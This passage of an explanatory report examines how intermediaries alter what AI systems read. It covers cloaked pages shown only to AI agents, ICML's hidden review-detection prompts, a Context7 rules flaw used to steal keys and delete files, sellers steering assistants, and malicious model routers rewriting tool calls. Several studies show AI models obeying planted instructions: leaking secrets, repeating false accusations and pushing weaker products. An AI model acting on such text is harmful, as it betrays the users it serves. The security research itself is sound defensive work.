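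According to Cloudflare's current documentation, the conversion drops scripts, styling, menus, and the page's header and footer. If the magazine printed "this list is out of date" in its footer, the parent's assistant would miss a warning that a person would see. The converted page also includes some text that people do not see, such as the description the owner wrote for search engines and any structured data (a machine-readable summary of the page's facts). An owner can put false statements there without human visitors noticing, as the makers of the fake DeBank site did with the name of their publisher.

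When the feature launched, Cloudflare gave every converted page a notice permitting AI companies to use the content for training, search and answers. Search Engine Journal advised publishers who were careful about AI access to check this before turning the feature on. By October 2026, Cloudflare was keeping a site's own notice if it had one and adding the permissive notice only if it didn't. Customers can also now limit the conversion to particular parts of a site.

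The notice was minor, but it shows how a network can make a statement in a publisher's name as a side effect of a convenience feature. An owner who wanted pages that AI readers could process with less computation also gave permission for training, perhaps without realising it.

### What the request reveals

A request for Markdown also means that an AI is probably reading. David McSweeney, a search consultant, objected that Cloudflare passes this request on to the site's origin server. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare’s Markdown for Agents AI feature has SEOs on alert* describes his demonstration, in which a site answered ordinary requests with its normal page and Markdown requests with a different page. Cloudflare then converted the different page to Markdown and delivered it to the AI. A dishonest site could use this to give AI systems altered product details or hidden instructions.

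McSweeney proposes fixing this by having Cloudflare remove the line from the request before contacting the site. Cloudflare's documentation, updated on 9 October 2026, does not mention this step.

The objection is correct, but the feature adds less danger than it may seem. Many AI crawlers and agents already identify themselves in every request, so a site owner can serve them a false page without Cloudflare. The new signal matters most for AI readers that do not otherwise identify themselves. Anyone can also request the Markdown version and compare it with the normal page, so this form of cloaking is fairly easy to check once somebody suspects it.

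Staff at the two largest Western search companies object more broadly to making a second version of a page, even an honest one. John Mueller of Google argued that language models have read ordinary web pages from the beginning and asked, "Why would they want to see a page that no user sees?" Fabrice Canel of Microsoft warned that search engines would crawl both versions anyway to check that they matched, doubling the load on the site. He added that versions meant only for machines often break because no human visitors see them and notice problems.

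Canel and Mueller were both talking about separate pages that site owners make for AI. Cloudflare's automatic conversion avoids part of Canel's complaint because it always starts from the current page. Mueller did not think this was enough. According to Search Engine Journal, he had earlier called serving Markdown to bots "a stupid idea", and in a discussion of Cloudflare's feature he asked why sites would add a parallel version instead of improving the one everybody uses. Google had not decided whether the feature counts as cloaking under its own rules. Those rules define cloaking more narrowly, as showing search engines and users different content to manipulate rankings and mislead people.

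Canel's strongest point is about checking. A Markdown page saves money only if the AI reader trusts it, because a reader that also fetches the normal page to compare them pays for both. Jono Alderson, another search consultant, called a machine-only page "a second candidate version of reality", and said that a system that sees both versions has to decide which one is right. Most agents will probably take the Markdown version without checking, because they request it to save tokens.

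### Two demonstrations of cloaking

In *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), SPLX, a company that tests the security of AI systems, showed how a dishonest site owner could mislead AI products. It built a website for an invented designer. Human visitors saw an ordinary portfolio, while visitors that identified themselves as AI products got a page accusing her of sabotage and ethical violations. Atlas, an OpenAI browser with ChatGPT built in, repeated the accusations, and SPLX reports that neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity, an AI search engine, noticed the inconsistency or checked the source.

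In the second test, SPLX invented a job and five candidates, each with a CV on a separate web page. Four of the CVs were the same for every visitor. When an AI product requested the fifth candidate's CV, the page had grander job titles and extra claims of leadership. Atlas read the five pages and gave her 88 out of 100, ten points more than the runner-up. When SPLX gave the same model files of the CVs that people see, she scored 26 and came last. The other four candidates had the same scores both times.

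The unchanged scores suggest that the altered CV caused the difference, rather than a general difference in how the model scored files and web pages. But SPLX reports only one ranking from each condition, for one set of five invented people. It also sells protection against the problem it describes, and its post includes no response from OpenAI or Perplexity.

The result is still easy to believe, because the altered pages contained false claims rather than instructions that a model could refuse. SPLX had also created a data void, since no other website mentioned the designer or the candidates. A search for a real person might have turned up something that contradicted the page.

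In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025), a researcher at the software company JFrog, tested an attack using an internal website that looked like documentation for a programming service. A person who opened the site saw normal documentation, but an AI agent received a page with instructions to prove its identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded when Zychlinski visited the site with Cursor, a programming tool, running each of three models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

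The paper does not report how many times Zychlinski ran each model, and it includes no reply from Cursor's maker or the model companies. One success per model shows that the attack was possible in 2025, but not how often it succeeds. All three models are more than a year old, and newer ones are generally better at resisting planted instructions. However, it is normal for programming documentation to ask for a key, and Zscaler's fake licence fee, a similarly ordinary request, fooled some later models.

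Neither test compared a cloaked page with the same false page shown openly to everyone, so the tests do not show that cloaking makes a model easier to fool, and there is no obvious reason why it would. Cloaking helps an attacker because people who open the page to check the AI's answer don't see the false version. A recruiter who doubted Atlas's ranking and opened the top candidate's page would find a modest, honest CV, and might conclude that the AI had made a mistake without suspecting the website.

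Zychlinski recommends that agents vary the technical details they reveal so that they look more like human visitors and a site cannot single them out. A disguised agent might then get the page that a dishonest site shows to humans, but honest sites might block it or serve it decoys, because delivery networks work hard to detect automated visitors that hide what they are. AI Labyrinth, for example, sets traps for suspicious crawlers but not for verified ones. Zychlinski also suggests keeping the model that plans a task away from untrusted pages, much as CaMeL does, and this could have protected the secret key.

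### Owner, network or intruder

Suppose the parent's assistant reads the magazine's recall list and the pressure cooker is missing, although people who open the page can see it. Several parties could have removed it, and the assistant would have a valid encrypted connection whichever one did.

| Who made the change | Pages within reach | What the magazine would find on its own server |
|---|---|---|
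| The magazine | Its own | The second version, or the software that produces it |
| The delivery network | Those of all its customers | The correct list |
| An intruder in the magazine's server | The magazine's | Altered files or software |
| An intruder in the magazine's account with the network | The magazine's | The correct list, because the change is in the network's settings |
| An intruder inside the network | Those of all its customers | The correct list |
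| The owner of a script on the page | Every page with the script, for visitors that run it | The correct list and the usual line of code |

SPLX and Zychlinski both acted as the site owner in the first row. When site owners lie, they usually lie about themselves or their own products. A magazine that publishes recalls has no evident reason to hide one from AI readers, but the cooker's manufacturer might do so on its own site.

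Cloudflare has shown that a delivery network can recognise suspected scrapers, add material to their copies of a page, and rewrite a particular line wherever it occurs on customers' sites. It did these things openly. Its influence over AI search is also growing. The Next Web's *Cloudflare spent a year blocking AI crawlers* reports on a pilot project in which Cloudflare tells OpenAI's search system which pages have changed and how good their traffic is. This may affect which pages ChatGPT finds and how soon, though it does not alter any page.

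The risk of losing customers would deter most networks, but not a buyer who never meant to keep the business going. Funnull bought the polyfill.io address, which every site that had added the line already trusted, so security systems that look for break-ins had nothing to detect. The owners of those sites could have learned about the sale from Betts's warning in February, four months before the public disclosure, but most had probably forgotten that the script was there.

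Funnull, which Censys describes as a content delivery company, is also the closest thing on record to a hostile delivery network. In May 2025 the United States sanctioned it for supplying computer infrastructure to hundreds of thousands of fraudulent investment sites, whose American victims had reported losing more than $200 million. The US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* also says that Funnull bought a repository of code used by web developers and altered it to send visitors to scam and gambling sites, which matches the polyfill.io attack. SecurityWeek has since reported evidence from the security company Hudson Rock that Funnull was probably a front for an operation that also involved North Korean hackers.

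All the known victims of the polyfill.io attack were people. As of December 2026, no hostile operator of a delivery network is publicly known to have targeted AI readers. As with advertising networks, this is only weak evidence that none has tried, and Zychlinski listed a large-scale search for cloaking aimed at agents as future work. No one described the polyfill.io attack for at least 17 days, even though it visibly redirected its victims to a betting site. An attack on AI readers could be harder to notice, because a parent whose assistant says there has been no recall would have no reason to complain.

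## Conference papers with instructions added by the organisers

In 2026 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added hidden instructions to every paper submitted to them, to catch reviewers who gave the papers to a language model after agreeing not to. Conference organisers are channel operators because they receive papers from authors and pass them on to reviewers. The ICML organisers later published what they had done and how many people they had caught, which makes this the best-documented case of a channel operator changing what AI systems read.

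### Authors who asked for praise

A conference like ICML decides which papers to accept by asking other researchers to read and score them. The work is unpaid and often anonymous, and some reviewers have a language model do it for them. By 2025 some authors were exploiting this by hiding requests for a favourable review in their papers. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that these papers were mostly in computer science and that their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

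Nil Mamano, a computer scientist, interviewed one of these authors for *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025). The author believed that an AI-written review had led to the rejection of an earlier paper, and got the idea of a hidden request from a post on X. A conference found the request and rejected the new paper without reviewing it. The author was unrepentant and compared the request to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it.

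The comparison doesn't quite work, because hot sauce only punishes the thief, while a request for praise also helps the person who planted it. In a 2025 statement that Willison (2025) quotes, ICML called such requests scientific misconduct and instead compared them to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. It also said that hidden text meant to detect reviewers' use of AI was acceptable.

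Requests for praise can work. *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* (Theocharopoulos, 2025) found that hidden instructions in English, Japanese and Chinese substantially changed the scores and verdicts a model gave papers, while instructions in Arabic had little or no effect. Authors have also kept making such requests. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026) reported that a publisher had retracted a biomechanics paper that contained one.

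### Two policies and a hidden mark

ICML 2026 received 24,661 papers and had almost 18,000 reviewers, who disagreed about whether to allow AI in reviewing. The organisers therefore wrote two policies. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use language models, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Under the permissive policy, they could use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper, suggest points for the review or write the review. ICML warned in its rules that it might reject the papers of reviewers who broke their policy.

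Authors could insist on the conservative policy for their paper, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. About half of the reviewers said they would accept either policy, a third preferred the permissive one and a sixth preferred the conservative one. The organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), say in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they assigned the conservative policy only to people who had chosen it or had said they would accept either.

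For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then added hidden text to the PDF instructing any language model to include both phrases in its review. If both appeared in a review of that paper, the reviewer had almost certainly given the PDF to a model and used what it wrote.

In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. That is at least ten times the highest rate Khodayari and colleagues measured for instructions found on web pages. One likely reason is that most of the web instructions were to abandon the task, while ICML's was to make a small addition to a review the model was already writing. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the rate also depended on how a model reads a PDF.

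The marks turned up in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers had someone read each one to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer noticing the hidden text and mentioning it. They then deleted the 795 reviews. They also deleted every other review by the 51 people who had the marks in more than half of their reviews, and removed those people from the conference.

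ICML requires papers to name an author who will review other people's work in return. The organisers rejected a paper if this reciprocal reviewer was among those they had caught. That affected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, and 398 of the 506 reviewers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration. (The first version of the announcement wrongly linked the 497 papers to all 506, and the organisers corrected it eight days later.)

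### Choosing the telltale words at random

The method came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). One of the four researchers, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair.

Rao and colleagues give three reasons why looking for wording that language models favour could lead to false accusations of using AI to write reviews. A person who naturally writes that way would come under suspicion with every review. People's writing also changes, partly because they read so much AI text, so old reviews are a poor guide to what a human might write now. Finally, a conference checks tens of thousands of reviews, so even a low error rate produces many mistakes.

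Their solution is to let chance decide which words count as evidence. In the simplest version, the organisers draw one phrase per paper from a list of N phrases and keep it secret. Suppose that a person writes a review without AI, and that it happens to contain k of the phrases on the list. The draw had nothing to do with the review, so each phrase on the list was equally likely to be the secret one:

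chance of a false match = k / N

The formula holds regardless of how the person writes or how common the k phrases are in other people's reviews. The organisers need no information about human writing beyond what they can count in the reviews they have.

A conference also needs to limit the chance of accusing even one innocent person among thousands, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. Adding up the chances for all the reviews gives an upper limit:

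chance of any false match ≤ listed phrases found in all reviews / N

One list that Rao and colleagues tested had about 110,000 entries. To keep the chance of any false match below one in 1,000, the reviews could contain no more than 110 listed phrases in total. If they contained more, the organisers would set aside some reviews with many listed phrases, or some phrases that appeared in many reviews, until the total was low enough. They must do this before they look up which phrases they assigned, or they could, even unintentionally, keep the cases that look guilty.

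The standard correction for repeated tests would have been useless here. It divides the allowed error rate equally among the reviews, so with 10,000 reviews, the test could flag a review only if it contained at most about a hundredth of a listed phrase. A review with the secret phrase contains at least one listed phrase, so the test could never flag any.

Rao and colleagues tried several kinds of mark on models popular in early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most reliable was a citation to a study that doesn't exist. In the best arrangement, it appeared in 98.6% of the reviews on average. The mark remained in more than 94% of marked reviews after another model reworded them. ICML's figure of more than 80% is a year newer, so it is a better guide to the models its reviewers would have used.

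To check for false accusations, the team searched for marks in past reviews from another machine-learning conference, whose papers had never contained any. Rao, Kumar and colleagues report no false matches among 28,028 reviews from 2021 and 10,022 from 2024 in *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*. Some of the 2024 reviewers had probably used AI, but any match would still have been a coincidence, because no model could have copied a mark that wasn't in the paper.

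### The chance of a coincidence

ICML required two phrases instead of one, which makes a coincidence much less likely. The number of different pairs in a list of 170,000 phrases is

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

Suppose a person's review happens to contain 20 of the listed phrases. Those phrases form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so the chance that one of these pairs is the one assigned to the paper is 190 in 14.4 billion, or about 1.3 in 100 million. ICML received roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy. If people had written all of them without AI and each contained 20 listed phrases, the expected number of false matches would be about 0.0007, or one in about 1,400 conferences of that size.

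With a single phrase per paper, each review would have had a 20 in 170,000 chance of a false match, and the organisers should have expected about six.

The figure of 20 is only an illustration, so the table repeats the calculation with other numbers.

| Listed phrases in each review | Pairs they form | Chance of a false match per review | Expected false matches in 53,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
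| 8 | 28 | 1 in 516 million | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 190 | 1 in 76 million | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1 in 2.9 million | 0.02 |

Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of any false match at 0.0001, which agrees with the first row. Even if every review contained 100 of the listed phrases, which seems far too many, a false match would be unlikely.

The calculation assumes that every pair was equally likely and that the draw did not depend on the paper's subject. If the organisers had picked phrases to suit each paper, an expert in the field would have been more likely to use them. Reviewers of the same paper had the same pair, so one coincidence could make another more likely, but this does not change the expected number of coincidences.

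The calculation also covers only matches that occur by chance. A reviewer who finds the hidden text and quotes it will include both phrases for an innocent reason, so the organisers needed people to read the flagged reviews. A match is evidence that a model wrote some of the review, not that it judged the paper. Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

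### Was the penalty fair?

The statistical evidence against the 506 reviewers is very strong, but the penalty is harder to defend. Most papers have several authors, and when the organisers rejected one because of its reciprocal reviewer, they also punished co-authors who may have broken no rule. At the conference's overall acceptance rate of 26.6%, about 130 of the 497 papers would otherwise have been accepted. But the reviewers had explicitly agreed to the policy, and ICML had published the possible penalty in advance. A reviewer loses almost nothing when a careless review is deleted, so a milder response might not have deterred anyone.

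Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, called the exercise a "sting operation" in Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026). He argued that reviewing at this scale had already lost its meaning and that conferences were assuming everyone cheats instead of asking what peer review is for. He predicted that the following year reviewers would check papers for marks.

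The organisers ran a randomised trial at the same time, which provides evidence on whether the ban improved the conference's decisions. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that, among papers whose authors allowed either policy, ICML moved a random tenth to the conservative one. It accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of the rest, a difference well within what chance would produce. Average scores were almost identical, and reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

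This suggests that the choice of policy had little effect on which papers were accepted. It does not show that AI use makes no difference, because many reviewers in both groups broke their rules. The better argument for enforcement is probably that some authors had asked for people to read their work, and the reviewers had promised to.

### NeurIPS and the wrong suspect

NeurIPS, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers for its December 2026 meeting. Its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) forbids reviewers to give papers to any AI system the conference has not approved. The conference planned an experiment in which each reviewer would be allowed to use an approved model for some papers but no model for others. The handbook also strictly forbids authors to plant instructions for AI reviewers.

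The last rule caused a problem. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review and sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), an article in The Transmitter that mistakenly calls NeurIPS a neuroscience conference, reports that Auer found an instruction in the first paper, assumed its authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection only after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it on Reddit.

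An anonymous ICML reviewer had described a similar near miss months earlier in the Reddit post *ICML: every paper in my review batch contains prompt-injection text* (2026). The reviewer was about to report the first paper for misconduct, but then found the same kind of instruction in every paper in the batch.

Both reviewers made a reasonable inference, since a reader who finds a hidden instruction in one document will naturally blame the person whose name is on it. The instruction's repetition across papers by unrelated authors pointed to the organisers, but a reviewer with only one paper could not have seen that. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, had even better evidence. She found the instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's version of a paper of her own, where she knew she had not written it.

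Auer objected mainly on grounds of trust, writing on LinkedIn, "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers ..." He also thought conferences should discuss how to use AI instead of prohibiting it, and that other reviewers, not knowing who had added the text, might be rejecting papers because of it. Atito called the hidden instructions a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review, and thought reviewers were blamed too much because they are the most visible part of the system.

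The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it was replying to every reviewer who noticed the text and asking them not to penalise the paper. It would not discuss the details because that would make the measure less effective. Shah, who had shared ICML's method with NeurIPS, defended it as "viable and feasible" and said researchers had overwhelmingly supported it at ICML.

Support from most researchers does not answer the objection about innocent authors. The committee replies only to reviewers who write in, so its explanation won't reach a reviewer who finds the text and quietly lowers the paper's score. The committee could fix this by telling all reviewers that the conference itself may add hidden text. Secrecy may also matter less than the committee believes. ICML's marking was publicly known for almost the entire review period, and the organisers still caught 506 people, though they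 might have caught more if nobody had known.

The committee has also not published enough to show whether NeurIPS reviewers have the same protection against coincidental matches. The phrases that The Transmitter quotes are ordinary, and a person might well use them in a review. Using such phrases is safe if the organisers drew them at random from a long list and required enough of them to match. If every paper carried the same phrases, the proof by Rao and colleagues would not apply, and a reviewer who often used one of them could repeatedly come under suspicion.

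### Only the careless

The 795 reviews are about 1.5% of those written under the conservative policy. This percentage is neither the share of reviewers who used AI nor the compliance rate of the models. It is the product of three things:

share flagged = share of reviews for which a model read the PDF × compliance rate × share of marks that survived

The same number of flagged reviews could result from very different rates of model use. If models followed the added instructions 80% of the time and reviewers pasted in everything the model wrote, a model read the paper for 1.9% of the reviews. If models complied at the same rate but nine in ten of the marks disappeared because reviewers edited the text, wrote their own or spotted the phrases, the share was 19%.

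Agarwal and colleagues wrote that the marking is not difficult to get around and may catch only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and copies the output. The count is therefore a lower bound on AI use.

The true figure was much higher. In July 2026 Kim and colleagues surveyed people who had reviewed for ICML or supervised reviews. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the conservative policy, 22.5% admitted to using a language model. The survey excluded everyone the organisers had already caught, so these were additional cases. The 506 people caught were about 5% of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under that policy. If the respondents were typical of the rest, ICML caught fewer than one in five of those who broke the rule. People who broke the rule may have been less willing to respond, in which case ICML caught an even smaller share.

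Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It classified only 52.2% of the reviews of conservative-policy papers as human-written. Such programs make mistakes, particularly with text that a person wrote and a model polished, and they lack a guarantee like the one Rao and colleagues proved. Still, Pangram's error would have to be very large for the true share of AI-assisted reviews to be only 1.5%.

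Some survey respondents praised the marking but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could avoid it. A model trained for security to ignore instructions in the documents it reads will ignore ICML's instructions as well as a fraudster's, since it can't tell that ICML's serve a good purpose. If developers succeed in making models follow such instructions less often, conferences will lose this test.

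The same marks also appeared in about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy. ICML took no action on these, because the reviewers were allowed to give papers to a model. Together with the 795, nearly 1,800 reviews contained words that a channel operator had chosen, a model had reproduced and a person had submitted as their own. Of the surveyed reviewers who used a model, 83.7% said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully. Some of those who left the phrases in may have been just as careful, since two odd phrases do not change a review's verdict and give the reviewer little reason to question them.

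## Documentation services and model routers

Context7, a service that supplies software documentation to coding assistants, delivered other people's text as trusted guidance, whereas the ICML organisers added their own text to other people's papers. Developers deliberately connect their agents to services like Context7 and to model routers, which pass requests to a model and return its replies.

### Guidance that anyone could write

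Programmers build on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. Libraries change often, so a model may have learned an outdated version. Upstash's Context7 is a tool server that gives assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code current library documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Context7 has more than eight million downloads. It probably has far fewer users, because one developer or automated system may download it many times.

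In March 2026 the security company Noma disclosed a flaw in Context7's Custom Rules, a feature that lets a library's maintainers tell assistants how to interpret its documentation. Context7 passed these rules to assistants unchanged, and anyone with a GitHub account could register a library and write rules for it. An attacker could write malicious rules and wait for a developer's assistant to look up the library, without having to break into Context7 or contact the victim.

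Noma's researchers created a poisoned entry that led an assistant to collect files containing passwords and keys, send them to a repository the attacker controlled, and delete files from the developer's machine. The demonstration does not show how often assistants would follow such instructions, but they could well do so more often than with instructions on web pages. Khodayari and colleagues thought that models notice an instruction more easily when it is in an odd place, but Context7's rules were where instructions normally appear, in material the assistant had requested.

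The attacker's rules reached only people whose assistants asked about that library, but an intruder inside Upstash could have altered the guidance for every library. Noma's researchers pointed out that attackers can manipulate the popularity rankings and trust scores that make a library look credible.

Noma told Upstash about the flaw on 18 February. Upstash began work the next day and on 23 February released a fix that cleans the rules before delivery and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

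The US National Vulnerability Database did not add an entry for the flaw until August. Its entry, *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected and gives a severity of 6.4 out of 10, or "medium". The score comes from the security company VulnCheck, whose advisory, *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, credits Noma's Eli Ainhorn with the discovery. Infosecurity Magazine had called the flaw critical. Part of the difference comes from the scoring system, which separates harm to the faulty product from harm to systems connected to it. VulnCheck recorded no harm to Context7 itself but high harm to the connected systems, in this case developers' machines.

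### Sellers who write their own records

A service can remove a rule that tells an assistant to delete files, but it is harder to decide what to do about a business that uses its own product's record to win customers. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., October 2026) tested how far such a business could steer an assistant that knows its user well. The seller in the study controls only the text attached to its own product. It cannot see the user's private information, change the published facts about any product or give the assistant new permissions.

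The team wrote 24 kinds of decision for the test, such as choosing a grocery membership or a piece of network software. Each had two user profiles and three difficulty levels, which made 144 cases. The assistant compared three products that all met the user's basic requirements, and it could make one proposal. The seller's product was the strongest of the three, roughly equal to the others, or weaker and more expensive. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the main assistant, and six models took turns playing the user.

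The researchers ran each case with a neutral record and with one containing instructions for the assistant. They used three existing test environments for assistants that offer help without being asked. The table gives the share of cases in which the simulated user chose the seller's product, averaged over the six user models.

| Environment | How the assistant learns about the user | Neutral record | With instructions |
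|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | Reads the user's notes | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | Receives selected details once the system decides to step in | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | Retrieves memories of earlier conversations | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Part of this increase comes from more users choosing a product at all. With GPT-5 playing the user in PARE, 36% of the neutral cases ended in a choice of product, compared with 90% of the cases with instructions. But the steering effect is large even among cases that ended in a choice, where the seller's share rose from about a third to 98% in PARE and from 51% to 81% in ProPerSim.

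When the seller's product was the weakest, no simulated user chose it with a neutral record. With instructions, between 12.5% and 89.6% of simulated users chose it, depending on the environment and the user model.

The most effective part of the instructions told the assistant to connect the product to what it knew about the user. The assistant could work out from the user's notes why that person might want the product, so the seller got a personal sales pitch without seeing any personal data. In PARE, with GPT-5 in both roles, an instruction to favour the product raised its share from 11.8% to 43.8% of cases. Adding the personal connection raised it to 79.9%, and adding offers of follow-up help as well raised it to 88.2%. Offers of help without the personal connection did worse than the plain instruction, at 34.0%.

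Wang and colleagues also tested longer conversations about 25 requests that the user had good reasons to refuse, such as unpaid work or a public endorsement. GPT-5 played both the assistant and the user. The assistant supported the seller's goal at some point in 92% of conversations with instructions and 32% without. The user fully agreed in only six of the 25 conversations with instructions and two of the 25 without.

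All the users were models, so these percentages do not predict what people would do. GPT-5 is more than a year old, but when the team tried five other models as the assistant, the seller's share also rose in all 15 combinations of environment and assistant.

A bigger limitation is that the team tested no defences. Its example instructions were falsely presented as coming from the platform or as recording the user's preferences, and a model that ignored such claims might resist most of the attack. Checking the product's facts would not reveal the attack, because the seller had not changed them, and checking the record's provenance would not either, because the seller did write it.

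### Changing a reply after the model has written it

When a coding agent needs to act, the model replies with a tool call that names a tool and gives details such as a command for the agent's software to run on the developer's computer. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) was the first systematic study of malicious routers.

The router does not have to intercept anything, because the developer enters its address in the agent's settings. Liu and colleagues describe two basic attacks from this position:

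- The router rewrites a tool call but keeps its format valid, so the agent's software accepts it.
- The router changes nothing and copies passwords, keys and other secrets from the traffic, which its customers cannot observe.

They also describe two ways a router can make its rewriting harder to catch. It can replace a software package's name with the name of one the attacker controls, which passes a check that covers only web addresses, or it can work normally until a chosen condition is met.

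A developer may not know how many routers handle their requests. Crosley's detailed account of the study, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), repeats the study's example of a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler uses a large routing service, and that service contacts the company that hosts the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but all four can read and change everything that passes through them.

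Resistance to planted instructions cannot help against a rewritten reply. Suppose a developer asks an agent to install a well-known program. The model reads nothing hostile and writes the correct command. The router then replaces the download address, and the agent's software fetches the attacker's program instead. The model had no opportunity to refuse, because it did not see the altered command before the software ran it. The compliance rate therefore has no place in the calculation:

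chance of harm per reply = chance that the router alters it × chance that the agent runs the altered command

If the developer approves each command, the last factor depends on how carefully they read it. If the agent runs commands automatically, the factor is close to 1 unless another control blocks them. The risk would be no lower for a model that never obeyed planted instructions.

CaMeL, which separates the planning model from untrusted material, would help only partly. Its plan is a model's reply, so a router could rewrite it on the way back. The rules CaMeL enforces on the user's own machine would still apply to the rewritten plan. They would not protect the parent who asked about the pressure cooker, because the router could change "recalled" to "not recalled" in the finished answer.

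Liu and colleagues built a router that carried out all these attacks to test whether agent software would notice. They sent 1,000 requests per type of attack through each of four agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. According to Crosley, none of the four checked whether the reply was intact. Rewritten commands arrived in a valid form every time, and swapped packages did 99.6% of the time. Agents might run the commands less often than this, because a permission prompt or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can do) could still stop them.

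### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues then looked for routers that were already doing this. They bought access to 28 from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley describes four steps for each router:

1. The researchers opened an account and obtained credentials.
2. They connected a coding agent in a sandbox and gave it realistic tasks that involved running commands, installing packages and handling files.
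3. They ran every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes.
4. A separate analysis agent reviewed the suspicious cases and classified them as harmless, possibly malicious or confirmed.

The team also exposed planted secrets to the routers. These included Amazon cloud credentials, set up so the team could detect any later use, and the key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ether.

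| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only when a condition applied | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took the planted cryptocurrency | 0 | 1 |

The theft cost the researchers less than $50. A router counted as injecting code only if it changed a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control, so the count of nine excludes harmless reformatting.

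The true number could be higher. One of the two conditional routers injected code only after 50 requests. The other did so only when the agent was running commands automatically on projects in the programming languages Rust or Go. A short test in another language would have missed both, and other routers may have had conditions that the researchers never triggered. The figure of 17 also leaves out any router that copied a credential without using it during the study.

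The injection rate was higher among paid routers (3.6%) than free ones (2%), but the paid figure comes from a single router, so a difference of one router would have doubled the rate or cut it to zero. The results are better evidence that injection can happen on paid routers too than that payment raises or lowers the rate.

An honest router can also send its customers' traffic to a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people used it to process 100 million tokens, and the traffic exposed the contents of more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not always tell from the logs whether a router operator or someone else had reused the key.

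In a second experiment, the team set up poorly protected routers at 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. Strangers found them and used them in working routes to models. These decoys handled about two billion tokens from other people's 440 Codex sessions and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without asking for approval. A hostile operator in the same position could have altered those commands without waiting for a special condition. These users' traffic had ended up on insecure routes, so the 91% figure may not hold for developers in general.

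### Three defences on the user's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that developers can adopt without help from a model company or router. A policy gate blocks commands that download from websites or install packages if those sources or packages are not on approved lists. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A log records requests and replies for later investigation. Crosley reports the results, which come from commands the researchers generated rather than from real traffic.

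| Defence | Rewritten commands stopped or flagged | Swapped packages stopped or flagged | Conditional attacks stopped or flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | Blocks 1.0% of legitimate commands |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | Flags 6.7% of legitimate commands |
| Log | None | None | None | About 1.26 kilobytes per entry |

The gate's perfect scores apply only to attackers who have not planned for it. In another test, the attacker knew about the gate and used a source it approved, and every attack got through. The gate also needs both lists, because a list of approved websites alone would not stop a swapped package.

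Screening produces too many false alarms to be used alone. If a router altered one tool call in every 1,000, screening would flag about 75 legitimate calls for each altered call it caught. When Liu and colleagues limited false alarms to 1%, screening caught 43.5% of rewritten commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

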